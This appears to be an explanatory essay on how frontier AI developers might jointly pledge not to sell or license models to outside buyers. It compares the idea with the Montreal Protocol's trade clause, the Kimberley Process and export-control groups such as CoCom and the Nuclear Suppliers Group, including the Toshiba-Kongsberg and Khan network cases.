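# Pledges not to sell or license frontier AI models to outsiders

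## What a pledge not to sell to outsiders contains

In a non-sale pledge, several sellers promise not to sell or license something to buyers outside an agreed group, and not to let their own customers pass it on to those buyers. Governments have long coordinated broadly similar limits on weapons. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, dozens of states restrict exports of arms and of goods with both civilian and military uses. They added spyware to the list in 2013, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Developers of frontier AI models (the most capable models at a given time) could make such a pledge.

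Suppose three frontier AI developers, A, B and C, write a common set of safety terms. A buyer that accepts the terms must keep records of how people use the model, cut off anyone who tries to use it for a cyberattack, and allow an outside audit. The developers then agree not to serve any buyer that has not accepted the terms. A software company asks A for access but refuses the audit, so A turns it away. B and C do the same. The company can now accept the terms, go without, or look for a fourth supplier.

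A, B and C are the pledge's members. The software company is an outside buyer as long as it refuses the terms, and the fourth supplier, which has promised nothing, is an outside seller. Leakage is the share of the restricted supply or capability that outside buyers obtain anyway. The case is invented, but three leading developers do cooperate. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told a Washington briefing that the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*).

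### The parts of the promise

A pledge binds the company that signs it, and the drafters have to decide whether it also binds subsidiaries and sales partners. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in mid-2025. The Forum, an industry non-profit, admits firms that can either develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. Amazon and Microsoft do both, since their cloud businesses also sell access to other developers' models. If Anthropic joined a non-sale pledge and Amazon did not, the pledge would apply to customers who use Anthropic's Claude models on Amazon's cloud only through a contract between the two companies.

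The members also have to say what they are withholding. They can list models by name, which is clear but goes out of date with the next release. Or they can set a capability threshold, which lasts longer but requires a test and somebody to run it. They could avoid arguing over the threshold by borrowing a government's, but if that threshold were classified, outside buyers could not be sure which products the pledge covered. The US order of June 2026 on frontier models allows officials to classify the benchmarking process that identifies a "covered frontier model", and leaves the decision to the director of the National Security Agency, as Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported. Sellers can also withhold updates, technical support and help with adapting a model to a customer's own data, all of which are worth something to a buyer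 that already has an older version.

In the case of A, B and C, the buyer is excluded because it chose not to sign, and it can end its exclusion by signing. Members could instead exclude buyers by country, ownership or intended use. Exclusion by ownership would be harder to end, because a company can change its mind about an audit more easily than it can change its owners.

Members also have to decide how far down the chain of resale the pledge applies. Suppose a firm accepts the terms, builds a tutoring service on A's model and sells the service to two thousand schools and businesses. If the pledge covers only A's direct customers, the software company that refused the audit can buy the tutoring service and use A's model without dealing with A. Members can close this gap with a flow-down term, a contract clause that requires a customer to impose the same restriction on its own customers.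 Businesses that build on frontier models already have reason to read their contracts for such clauses. Tam, in *United States*, a lawyer's guide to frontier safety requirements, advises them to check agreements with developers for new safety and reporting duties. But A has a contract only with the tutoring firm, so with each further resale A relies more on other companies to enforce the restriction.

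Almost any workable pledge will have exceptions, probably for contracts that were already running when the members signed, government customers, and security researchers who need access to find faults. These initial exceptions probably matter less than who can add new ones. If each member can grant waivers alone, one can take a customer that another has just refused and call it a research partner. If every waiver needs the consent of all the members, the pledge is stricter, but decisions take longer and each member gets a say in its rivals' business.

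It is also difficult to check whether members have kept their word, because the evidence lies in customer lists and sales contracts, which competitors do not normally show one another. Members could certify their own compliance, or hand the records to an outside auditor or a government agency. One possible model comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which Anthropic's chief executive proposes that every frontier developer give outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, to verify whether it follows its safety practices and commitments (Amodei, 2026). The proposal concerns how companies train and safeguard models. The evaluators could in principle examine sales records too, but they would need a mandate to do so and different skills.

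### How developers sell frontier models

How much these provisions can achieve depends on how the buyer gets access to the model. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer. Under hosted access, the customer uses the model over the internet while the developer or a cloud company keeps the weights.

The developer has the most control when it sells hosted access directly, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets the customer's software send requests to the model. The developer signs the contract, takes the payment and can log requests. It can refuse an account, limit it, or close it within minutes, but it may not know who is behind the account.

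Subscriptions to chat and coding applications run on the same machines, so the developer can cut them off just as fast. They are harder to control because the accounts are numerous and small. A subscriber may supply little more than an email address and a card number, and an employee of the software company that refused the audit could take out a personal subscription and use it at work. A pledge written for large corporate contracts would have to specify whether ticking a box counts as accepting the safety terms.

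On a cloud marketplace, a cloud company offers the model alongside those of other developers, and it usually verifies customers' identities and bills them. The developer can withdraw its model from the marketplace, but it generally needs the cloud company's help to remove a single customer, and it may see little of what that customer does.

Many people use frontier models inside products built by other companies, without choosing the model themselves. In *The Great Segmentation*, the venture investor Tunguz writes that business software suppliers pick a model and deliver it as part of a package that customers can take or leave, and gives Salesforce's use of Claude as an example. The model's developer deals with the supplier and may not know who the users are. It can require the supplier to drop a particular customer, but if the supplier refuses, the developer's only remaining option is to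 cut off the whole product, including for customers who did nothing wrong.

Some customers want the weights themselves, typically because they will not send sensitive data to someone else's machines. A developer that licenses weights to such a customer can forbid resale, reserve a right to inspect, sue for breach, and stop supplying new versions. But it can no longer shut the model off, unless it has tied the model to hardware that it still controls in some way.

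A pledge not to sell a restricted model to outsiders also has to rule out publishing its weights, because any outsider could download published weights. The developer may attach a licence that bars certain uses or users, but this does little to stop them, since the developer has no list of who holds a copy and cannot recall one.

### What the members want from it

Members may refuse to sell to outsiders because they want to deny them a capability, press them into joining, or protect themselves against sellers with looser rules and lower prices. One way to distinguish these reasons is to ask what members should do when an outside buyer offers to accept the safety terms.

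If the pledge is meant to press outsiders to join, members should immediately accept an outsider who asks to. Access to the models is the reward for joining, and the pledge works best when few buyers remain outside it. Leakage weakens the pressure by making it easier to stay outside, but members can tolerate some leakage as long as joining is still the better option.

If a pledge is meant to deny outsiders the model, a buyer's offer to meet conditions may make no difference. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership*, a policy paper on competition with China, urges the United States and its allies to avoid helping the Chinese Communist Party catch up in AI. Someone with that view would not sell a frontier model to a Chinese military supplier because the supplier had agreed to keep good records. Leaks also matter far more when the aim is denial, because a single leaked copy of the weights could defeat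 it.

One rationale for a pledge is that it protects sellers from being undercut. If only A insists on an audit, buyers who dislike audits go to B, and A either loses the revenue or drops the audit. Amodei describes the general problem as a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives. If A, B and C all insist, none of them loses customers to the other two by being careful. On this view, the members should admit a buyer that offers to sign, provided it bears the same costs as everyone else, and the leakage that hurts them is business lost to sellers outside the pledge.

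Developers can use the same logic to protect profits that have little to do with safety, and in practice their motives are mixed. US developers fear that users in China are making imitations of their models that could take customers by charging less and also endanger national security, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. The newspaper also reports, based on one unnamed person's account, that US officials estimate American developers lose billions of dollars in profit a year. A rule against serving the suspected imitators would address both worries, so its wording would not show which one mattered more.

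The terms that A, B and C wrote suit a pledge meant to press outsiders to join and to prevent undercutting. They are poorly suited to denying access, because any buyer willing to sign gets the model.

### Other ways for a customer to meet a refusal

A company may be unable to buy a frontier model for reasons other than a joint pledge. Under a joint pledge, the seller has promised the other parties not to sell to outsiders, so it breaks its word to them if it starts selling.

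A company that follows its own sales policy has no obligation to other sellers to refuse a sale, and it can change the policy at any time. In the summer of 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each had their own rules on Chinese-owned customers. The Atlantic Council found differences among these rules, which is some evidence that they did not come from a shared pledge. Matching rules would not have proved that a pledge existed, because companies that face the same laws and risks may well adopt the same rule without consulting one another.

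An agreement to share information about threats obliges developers only to share it. The Frontier Model Forum's member firms signed such an agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*, it covers vulnerabilities such as ways around a model's safeguards, threats such as particular attackers and their methods, and worrying capabilities. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect unauthorised distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. A developer that receives a warning about an account can still choose to serve it. If all three companies closed the account in the same week, the effect on the customer would be much like that of a joint refusal, but it would be a joint refusal only if the companies had agreed to act together.

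A government order creates a duty to the state. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models, Fable and Mythos, to comply with a directive from the US Department of Commerce. It restored access on July 1, after the department lifted the restrictions. Anthropic did not need any rival's agreement to stop or resume. An order can also bind companies that would never have joined a pledge, but only within the government's jurisdiction. The episode moved quickly partly because of how the models were sold, since no directive could have suspended copies of the weights that customers were already running on their own machines.

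### The public record up to December 2026

As of early December 2026, no group of AI developers had publicly promised one another to refuse sales to outsiders, though they had made many other joint promises. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others agreed to set limits on acceptable risk and to stop developing a model that exceeded them, according to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*. Those commitments govern what each company builds, whoever its customers are. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leaders of six companies signed in September 2026, covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In December, several developers signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, a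 British initiative. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse describes commitments to safe and transparent design and to human control, reports no limit on whom the signatories may serve, and says it is unclear whether the principles are binding.

The closest thing to joint withholding is a statement that OpenAI and Anthropic issued on December 5, 2026. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were strengthening safeguards so that their models would not help anyone develop new attacks. These restrictions applied to paying customers and non-customers alike and did not exclude any class of buyer, and neither company promised the other to keep them in place. The two companies seldom communicate jointly, according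 to AFP in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), so a shared rule about customers would probably have attracted notice.

Proposals for closer coordination have not filled the gap either. Amodei's September essay calls on developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and warns that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants companies to set standards together voluntarily while legislation catches up. Those standards could include one for customers, but the later outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) covers risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators and the speed of development,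 but not sales.

The evidence above covers only what companies and governments have chosen to publish. The US government has not released its list of "trusted partners", the organisations that get early access to the most powerful models, and Fortune's source said that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework behind it. Nothing in that reporting points to a private agreement among developers about whom to refuse, but such an agreement might not have left a public trace.

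## Excluding outsiders so that they join

Governments have more experience than AI companies of withholding goods from outsiders to get them to join. They do it with a non-party trade clause, a treaty rule that restricts trade with countries that have not joined. The best known is in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which countries agreed to cut, and later to phase out, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), halons and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, aerosols and electronics. Without a trade clause, a country that stayed out could have kept making and exporting CFCs while members paid for substitutes.

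### The trade clause in the Montreal Protocol

According to the current treaty text in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, the parties (the countries that have joined) had to ban imports of the main CFCs and halons from non-parties from 1 January 1990 and exports to them from 1 January 1993. The import ban threatened non-parties that made the chemicals and needed customers, while the export ban threatened those that had to buy them abroad.

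In the 1987 version of the treaty, which the UNEP Ozone Secretariat also publishes, the export ban applied only to developing-country parties. Industrialised parties could still sell to non-parties, but from 1993 every tonne they sold this way counted towards their own consumption, which the treaty capped. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains that negotiators wanted exporting countries to persuade their customers to join. Later amendments extended the export ban to all parties.

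The parties then listed products that contained CFCs or halons, including car air conditioners, refrigerators, aerosols and portable fire extinguishers, and agreed to stop importing them from non-parties. They also considered goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents. In 1993 they concluded that a ban on these was not feasible, as the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/17* records. Their technical experts had found that tests for residues would be very expensive, and that electronics often had no residue left to detect. AI developers would have a similar problem if they tried to restrict software written with a frontier model, since the code need not contain any part of the model.

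A country could escape all these bans without joining. Parties could trade with it as usual if it had submitted data showing that it fully complied with the treaty's controls and a meeting of the parties agreed that it did. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/17B* exempted Colombia on these grounds from January 1993 until the treaty took effect there. The Secretariat's *Decision IV/17C* let other non-parties obtain a provisional exemption by declaring their compliance and sending supporting data by 31 March 1993. The parties were therefore punishing countries mainly for using the chemicals rather than for not joining.

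The clause also applies separately to each group of chemicals. A country that has joined the treaty but has not accepted the controls on a newly added chemical counts as a non-party for trade in that chemical. The parties could therefore add controls and use the same trade threat against countries that had already joined. By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the original protocol, but only 72 had ratified the Copenhagen Amendment, which added further substances.

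### What brought countries in

Membership became universal in 2009, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. It is harder to say how much of that growth the trade clause produced.

South Korea is the best evidence for the clause. Its factories met 36 per cent of the country's demand for the controlled chemicals in 1989 and 52 per cent in 1990, and the OECD judged that it could probably have become self-sufficient. But Korea also exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, much of it to markets that the treaty's trade provisions put at risk. It joined in February 1992. In 1993 the parties dropped the idea of banning goods made with CFCs, so they turned out to be unable to carry out part of the threat that Korea had faced.

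Korea had other reasons to join, including financial help, access to substitute technologies and a ten-year grace period for developing countries. The timing of other countries' decisions also suggests that the trade clause was not enough by itself. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before 1990, although the clause had been in the treaty from the start. China and India said they would join only if they received adequate funding. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs, and membership then rose quickly. The OECD concluded that it was impossible to separate the effects of the money from those of the trade restrictions.

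Statistical studies don't settle the question either. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, used the dates on which countries ratified the protocol to estimate whether one country's decision sped up or delayed the others'. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, read Wagner's results as showing that early members drew others in because of the trade restriction. But Bernauer, Kalbhenn, Koubi and Spilker (2013) studied treaties more generally and found that assistance provisions substantially increased participation.

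Some large American chemical companies had their own interest in the treaty. They already held patents on the next generation of coolants and expected the mix of trade restrictions and subsidies to speed up worldwide adoption (Rabe 2026). Because substitutes were on the way, joining was easier for everyone. Countries would have been much harder to recruit if the treaty had asked them to give up refrigeration.

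Countries that joined did not always change their conduct immediately. Korea's consumption of the main CFCs and halons was about 15 per cent higher in 1994 than in 1986, and China's had almost doubled. The grace period, one of the concessions made to get these countries to join, allowed these increases.

### Barrett's tipping point

The economist Scott Barrett argues that a trade clause changes each country's incentive to join. Without one, a country benefits from other countries' cuts whether or not it makes any itself, so it does best by leaving the cuts to them. If the members refuse to trade with outsiders, a country that stays out loses trade, and it loses more as more countries join. At some number of members, which Barrett calls the tipping point, the remaining countries join out of self-interest.

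Suppose there are ten identical countries. Joining costs a country $11 billion, mostly for new equipment and more expensive chemicals. A country that stays out loses $2 billion of trade with each country that has joined. This example ignores the small benefit that a country gets from its own cuts. When five countries have joined, staying out costs $10 billion, which is less than the cost of joining, so the others stay out. When six have joined, staying out costs $12 billion, so a seventh joins. That raises the cost of staying out to $14 billion, and the last three countries join too.

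Reaching that point is difficult. The first country to join pays $11 billion and avoids no loss. Even a group of six is unstable, because each member has only five partners and would save $1 billion by leaving, but a group of seven is stable. The countries can solve this by agreeing that the treaty takes effect only once seven of them have ratified it, so that none risks paying to join a group that is too small. Barrett and Dannenberg interpret the Montreal Protocol's minimum number of ratifications this way.

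The example so far leaves out what the ban costs the members, who also lose trade with everyone outside. Barrett included this loss in a 2016 model, which lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) set out. If each member loses $2 billion of trade with each outsider, the costs in the example become:

| Countries already in | Cost of staying out | Cost of joining, ignoring members' lost trade | Cost of joining, counting members' lost trade |
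|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $11 billion | $29 billion |
| 5 | $10 billion | $11 billion | $19 billion |
| 6 | $12 billion | $11 billion | $17 billion |
| 7 | $14 billion | $11 billion | $15 billion |
| 8 | $16 billion | $11 billion | $13 billion |
| 9 | $18 billion | $11 billion | $11 billion |

The tipping point rises from six members to eight. A fund that pays $6 billion of each country's joining cost lowers it back to six, or from six to three if members' lost trade is ignored. This fits the OECD's account of the Montreal Protocol, in which funding led China and India to join, and trade restrictions then made joining the best choice for practically everyone else. Real countries differ in size, and losing access to the American or European market hurts far more than losing access to a small one.

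Barrett and Dannenberg also tested the idea in a laboratory, where groups of players voted on whether to link trade to a shared goal. Under one rule, a single vote committed the whole group. Under the other, the link took effect only if a majority large enough to pass the tipping point voted for it. Groups attempted the link more often under the single-vote rule but were less likely overall to end up cooperating.

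This works only if outsiders believe the threat. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett writes that the Montreal parties never had to carry out their threat to cut off trade. He thinks it was credible because cutting off trade would have helped the parties by keeping CFC production from moving abroad. But he warns that more severe threats are usually less believable, and that countries may retaliate against a blunt restriction with their own if they think the agreement behind it is unfair.

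### Diamonds and hazardous waste

The Kimberley Process has succeeded in recruiting governments to a trading group that excludes outsiders. Governments set it up in the early 2000s to stop rebel groups from funding wars with rough diamonds. Each participating government certifies that the rough diamonds it exports have not funded these groups, and participants trade rough diamonds only with one another. Producers have a strong reason to join because those that stay out lose access to almost all the main cutting and trading centres. *Kimberley Process stalls again on conflict diamond reform* (2025) reports that delegates from 86 member countries attended the November 2025 plenary in Dubai.

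Participants have also excluded some of their own members. They removed the Republic of Congo in 2004 because it was exporting far more diamonds than it could account for, and readmitted it three years later. They suspended exports from the Central African Republic in 2013 after rebels seized power, but United Nations investigators found that traders kept smuggling stones out through neighbouring countries. Rough diamonds are easy to carry over a border and mix with local production, and once an official has certified the mixed parcel, a buyer can hardly tell where each stone came from. The country's legal exporters lost their market because of the suspension, while smugglers continued to trade.

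The other long-running problem is what the certificate covers. The official definition of a conflict diamond includes only rough diamonds that finance rebel movements against legitimate governments, and leaves out violence by governments themselves. Krawitz explains in *How to define conflict diamonds?* that any change needs the agreement of every participant. In 2018 campaign groups, the diamond industry and Canada proposed a wider definition that included forced labour and widespread violence, but other participating states resisted it, according to IPIS, a Belgian research institute. The 2025 plenary was the third in a row that failed to resolve the question. The European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, complained afterwards in its statement *Kimberley Process* (2025) that participants could not even discuss Russian diamonds, which it said made up around a third of world production.

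The Kimberley Process attracted many members, but it required little of them and let any member veto stricter requirements. The parties to the Montreal Protocol avoided this problem by treating a country that rejected a new control on a chemical as an outsider for that chemical only. A group of AI developers could do the same. If they later required, say, testing against biological misuse, a customer that refused could keep the models it already had and lose access only to newer ones.

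The Basel Convention's ban on trading hazardous waste with non-parties puts much less pressure on outsiders, because parties may still trade with them under separate agreements that meet certain environmental conditions. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. It still trades waste with Canada and other wealthy countries under such agreements, so it has lost little by staying out. *Non-party trade provisions in multilateral environmental agreements*, a comparison written for negotiators of a plastics treaty, recommends that they consider a complete ban on imports of plastics and plastic waste from non-parties.

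### Recruiting with access to AI

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, proposed a similar bargain for AI among states in *Chips for Peace* (2024). The United States and its democratic allies would regulate their own frontier AI development, share the benefits of safe AI with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stop non-members from undercutting these commitments. They could use export controls on AI chips and limits on cloud computing to restrain non-members. Other countries would therefore have reason to join, both to share in the benefits and to keep their access to hardware.

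Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a similar idea a few months later in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its lead in AI and offer the benefits to a widening group of countries in return for supporting its strategy of promoting democracy. O'Keefe's condition is mainly about how a country regulates AI, but a country could regulate AI very carefully and still not meet Amodei's condition, which is mainly about which side it takes.

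Both proposals are for governments, and the tipping argument does not fully apply to companies that sell AI models. In the ten-country example, an outsider loses one more market each time a country joins. Under a pledge among developers, an outside buyer loses suppliers, and it may lose very little until the last good one joins. If A and B refuse to sell to the software company from the earlier example, it can still use C's model. Once C joins, the company may have to choose between the audit and a much weaker model. It matters less how many other buyers have accepted the audit, unless they start to require their own suppliers to accept it too. The developers would therefore need to recruit one another before they could put much pressure on customers.

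A pledge would also lack most of the pressure that the import ban added to the Montreal Protocol. Korea was vulnerable to the ban because it wanted to sell electronics to the protocol's parties. A promise not to sell models to outsiders does not restrict the outsiders' own sales. Governments could add that pressure, for example by refusing to buy software from firms that reject the safety terms, but AI developers have few ways to apply it themselves.

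The more basic condition is that outsiders must be allowed to join. Suppose A, B and C exclude every company with Chinese owners. A Chinese-owned firm that keeps perfect records and accepts every audit is still excluded, so it gains nothing from the developers by doing either. Each additional seller that joins the pledge leaves the firm worse off but gives it no more reason to accept the terms. Its best response is to find another supplier or help build one.

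Taiwan could not join the Montreal Protocol, however carefully it controlled its chemicals, because most governments did not recognise it as a state. In 1993 British officials asked European partners to agree that the protocol's trade controls did not apply to Taiwan, and wanted European law to keep the treaty's phrase "any State not party", according to the memo *Montreal Protocol: Taiwan* (1993). Taiwan did adopt its own phase-out policies, which *Environmental Policies and Countermeasures for Phase-Out of Ozone-Depleting Substances (ODS)* (2024) follows over thirty years.

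Developers that want to change outsiders' conduct could include an exception like Colombia's. A buyer that cannot sign because of its ownership or its country's laws would get access if an auditor confirmed that it met the same terms in practice. The developers would have to trust the auditor, and some governments would forbid the sale anyway. Without such an exception, a ban by nationality can at most keep the models from the people it excludes. That may be all its supporters want, as it is for the states that restrict exports of nuclear and missile technology.

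## Excluding outsiders to deny them a capability

States that want to keep weapons technology from particular buyers coordinate through supplier groups, in which the main exporting governments agree on what to control and when to refuse a sale. During the Cold War, Western governments restricted sales to communist countries through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which lasted from 1949 to 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) covers nuclear technology, and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers missiles and drones that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

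None of these groups is based on a treaty. The governments promise one another to follow shared rules and then apply them through national law, so an exporter deals only with its own government. CoCom's founders may never have written their promise down, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress.

### How a supplier group works

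Members first agree on a list of controlled goods. CoCom had separate lists for munitions, nuclear items and industrial goods. Most of the arguments were about the industrial list because it included goods like computers and jet engines, which European members wanted to sell. By one estimate, the embargo list had 86 items in November 1949, 285 in January 1952 (during the Korean War) and 118 by July 1958.

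A buyer can get around an export control list by buying goods that are not on it. In the early 1990s, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group learned that Iraq had bought unlisted dual-use goods and used them to make listed nuclear equipment. They added a dual-use list in 1992 and, in 2004, a "catch-all" rule, which lets a government stop the export of any nuclear-related item that may be meant for a weapons programme.

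An exporter that wants to sell a listed item applies to its own government for a licence, and in most groups that government decides alone. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) describes licensing as a national decision and does not decide applications collectively. CoCom was much stricter, since a government needed every other member's consent to allow the sale of an embargoed item.

Members rarely withheld that consent. They turned down 12 of 1,380 requests in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977, and the United States objected to 30 of those 31. These figures don't show that CoCom was lax, because exporters had little reason to apply when they expected a refusal. Governments also settled some difficult cases privately instead of bringing them to the committee.

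The veto also led to delays and suspicion. CoCom's approval added an average of 40 days to most American export cases, and American reviewers held up other members' requests for even longer. Some foreign officials and businesses suspected that the United States was delaying these requests to help its own companies. French officials complained that members blocked a rival's product until they could make it themselves.

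The other groups have no veto over sales, so they need a way to stop one member from selling what another has refused. Otherwise the buyer gets the goods and the more careful country loses the business. The *Missile Technology FAQs* from BIS, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, describe a "no undercut" policy in the NSG, the MTCR and the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological weapons. A government that refuses a licence notifies the other members, who consult it before approving the same or a similar export to the same user, but may still approve it. The policy does not apply to catch-all refusals, although many governments take those into account anyway.

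Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have promised less, because its *Initial Elements* (1996) does not oblige them to refuse a sale that another member has refused. A member that approves an essentially identical sale of a sensitive item within three years of the refusal must notify the others within 60 days, by which time the goods may have left the country.

Suppose government A has refused to license a sale and an exporter in country B applies to make the same one:

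| Group | What government B must do | Who can stop the sale |
|---|---|---|
| CoCom | Get every member's consent first | Any member, unless B claims an overriding national interest |
| NSG and MTCR | Consult A first | Only B |
| Wassenaar | Notify the other members within 60 days of approving it | Only B |

Refusal notices can also build up a shared record. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group amended its guidelines to call for particular restraint in selling sensitive nuclear technology to a country if more than one member has issued refusals to organisations there.

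The reliability of CoCom's record depends on what members reported. In 1976 an American company, Cyril Bath, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government first refused, then changed its mind because France was already selling similar machines there. But France had never asked CoCom's permission and would not admit to the sales, so CoCom refused the American request. Wrubel (1989) uses the case in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* to show how a member could gain by not submitting its exports to the committee.

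Most of these groups also try to control resale. The NSG requires a buyer's government to promise not to pass the most sensitive items to a third country without the supplier's consent. The MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer* extend a similar promise to replicas and derivatives, so a country that buys a rocket engine and copies it needs permission to sell the copy. The United States went further and required foreign companies to get an American licence before re-exporting many American goods. This worked like a flow-down term enforced by a government, but several allies thought it infringed their sovereignty.

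Wassenaar's rules can change only by consensus, which makes them hard to tighten. Russia was a founding member, according to a participant list reproduced by the WTO, so it can block the addition of a new technology to the control list even if every other member wants it.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union tried to buy advanced milling machines from Toshiba Machine, a Japanese toolmaker. The company refused and apparently lost the order to a French rival. When Soviet officials returned in 1979 and 1980, Toshiba Machine's president told the export sales manager to "do what had to be done to get the business". Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise* takes this account from a New York law firm's investigation, commissioned by Toshiba Machine's parent company.

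CoCom barred sales to the Soviet bloc of machine tools that could move along three or more independent axes. The Soviet buyers wanted nine-axis machines, which could cut smoother and therefore quieter submarine propellers. The Soviets had learned from John Walker, an American who spied for them, that the United States was tracking their submarines by their noise.

In 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to sell the Soviet Union four of these machines for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high and weighed more than 220 tonnes, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). The company told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler two-axis model for a civilian electricity project in Leningrad. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computer controls and told its own government a matching story. The machines went to a Leningrad shipyard.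 Toshiba Machine later sold four five-axis machines for another $10.7 million, this time passing them off as drilling equipment.

The sellers shipped the machines openly to the Soviet Union and lied only about what the machines were and who would use them. The licence application named a model that did not appear in Toshiba's sales brochures, but no inspector questioned it. When Soviet officials visited the factory, engineers demonstrated only the machines' simple functions during working hours and waited until the plant was empty to show what else they could do.

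A disgruntled employee of a trading company that had helped with the sale eventually reported it. The Japanese ministry's first inquiry failed because Toshiba Machine's executives all told the same false story. A CIA officer's account, *The Toshiba Case* (1990), records that the United States raised the matter with Japan twice in 1986. Japan denied the allegations both times, the second time relying on information from Toshiba. Japan admitted the violation only in mid-1987, about six years after the first contract.

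Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had also sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years. Of the governments involved, only West Germany's had cooperated with the investigation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. CoCom's members had agreed on what to withhold, but each relied on its own officials to check its companies, and some had very few. Norway had six people overseeing export licences, while the US Commerce Department's licensing office alone had 488.

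CoCom could not punish anyone, so national governments did. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million, and raised the maximum prison term for export violations from three years to five. Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company. In 1988 the US Congress imposed trade sanctions, although the Reagan administration had argued that punishing allied companies would make their governments less willing to cooperate.

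### The Khan network

In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked for a Dutch company affiliated with Urenco, a European uranium enrichment consortium. He stole designs for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. Back in Pakistan he ran an effort to buy the parts abroad, exploiting weak European and Japanese export controls (The Dispatch, 2021). He later sold nuclear equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

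Libya wanted a complete enrichment plant with 10,000 centrifuges. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* estimates that this meant buying or making about a million parts. A Malaysian company, Scomi Precision Engineering, agreed to produce up to about 15 per cent of the components for Khan's network. According to Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia*, workshops in Turkey assembled motors and frequency converters, using some parts from Europe, and the network shipped these to Dubai under false end-user certificates.

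Khan's main middleman was B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman who divided his time between Dubai and Kuala Lumpur. Time's *The Man Who Sold the Bomb* reports that he ran a front company called SMB Computers, which sold the Malaysian parts to Libya as "used machinery". The sale was part of a $100 million contract. According to Dawn, a Malaysian police report later cleared Scomi and recommended that international inspectors investigate several Europeans.

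The network avoided the NSG's controls partly by working in countries outside the group, such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, which had not promised to apply its licensing rules. But it also recruited suppliers inside NSG countries (Albright and Hinderstein 2005). An official there who would have refused to license the export of a centrifuge might see nothing unusual in the export of a motor or an aluminium tube.

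The theft of the designs made this possible. Khan now needed other people only to make the parts, not to sell him a complete centrifuge. The group's resale conditions could not bind him because no supplier had knowingly given him the designs. Supplier groups can slow the spread of equipment, but they have much less control over know-how that has already leaked.

In October 2003 officials in the Italian port of Taranto removed five containers of Malaysian-made centrifuge parts from the BBC China, a German-owned ship sailing from Dubai to Libya. Two months later Libya agreed to give up its nuclear weapons programme.

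### Exceptions for India and Pakistan

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) was formed in response to India's 1974 test of a nuclear device, which India had built with technology supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier governments began meeting in London the next year. From 1992, the group's members would sell reactors, fuel and other specialised nuclear items to a country without recognised nuclear-weapon status only if it accepted international inspection of all its nuclear activities. India could not meet this condition without giving up its weapons.

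In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule against nuclear exports to countries that don't accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities. The United States had agreed in 2005 to work towards civilian nuclear trade with India and wanted the other members to allow it. In return, India separated its civilian and military nuclear facilities, accepted inspection of the civilian ones and promised to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. Members may now supply the inspected facilities, and they report to one another on the sales they approve.

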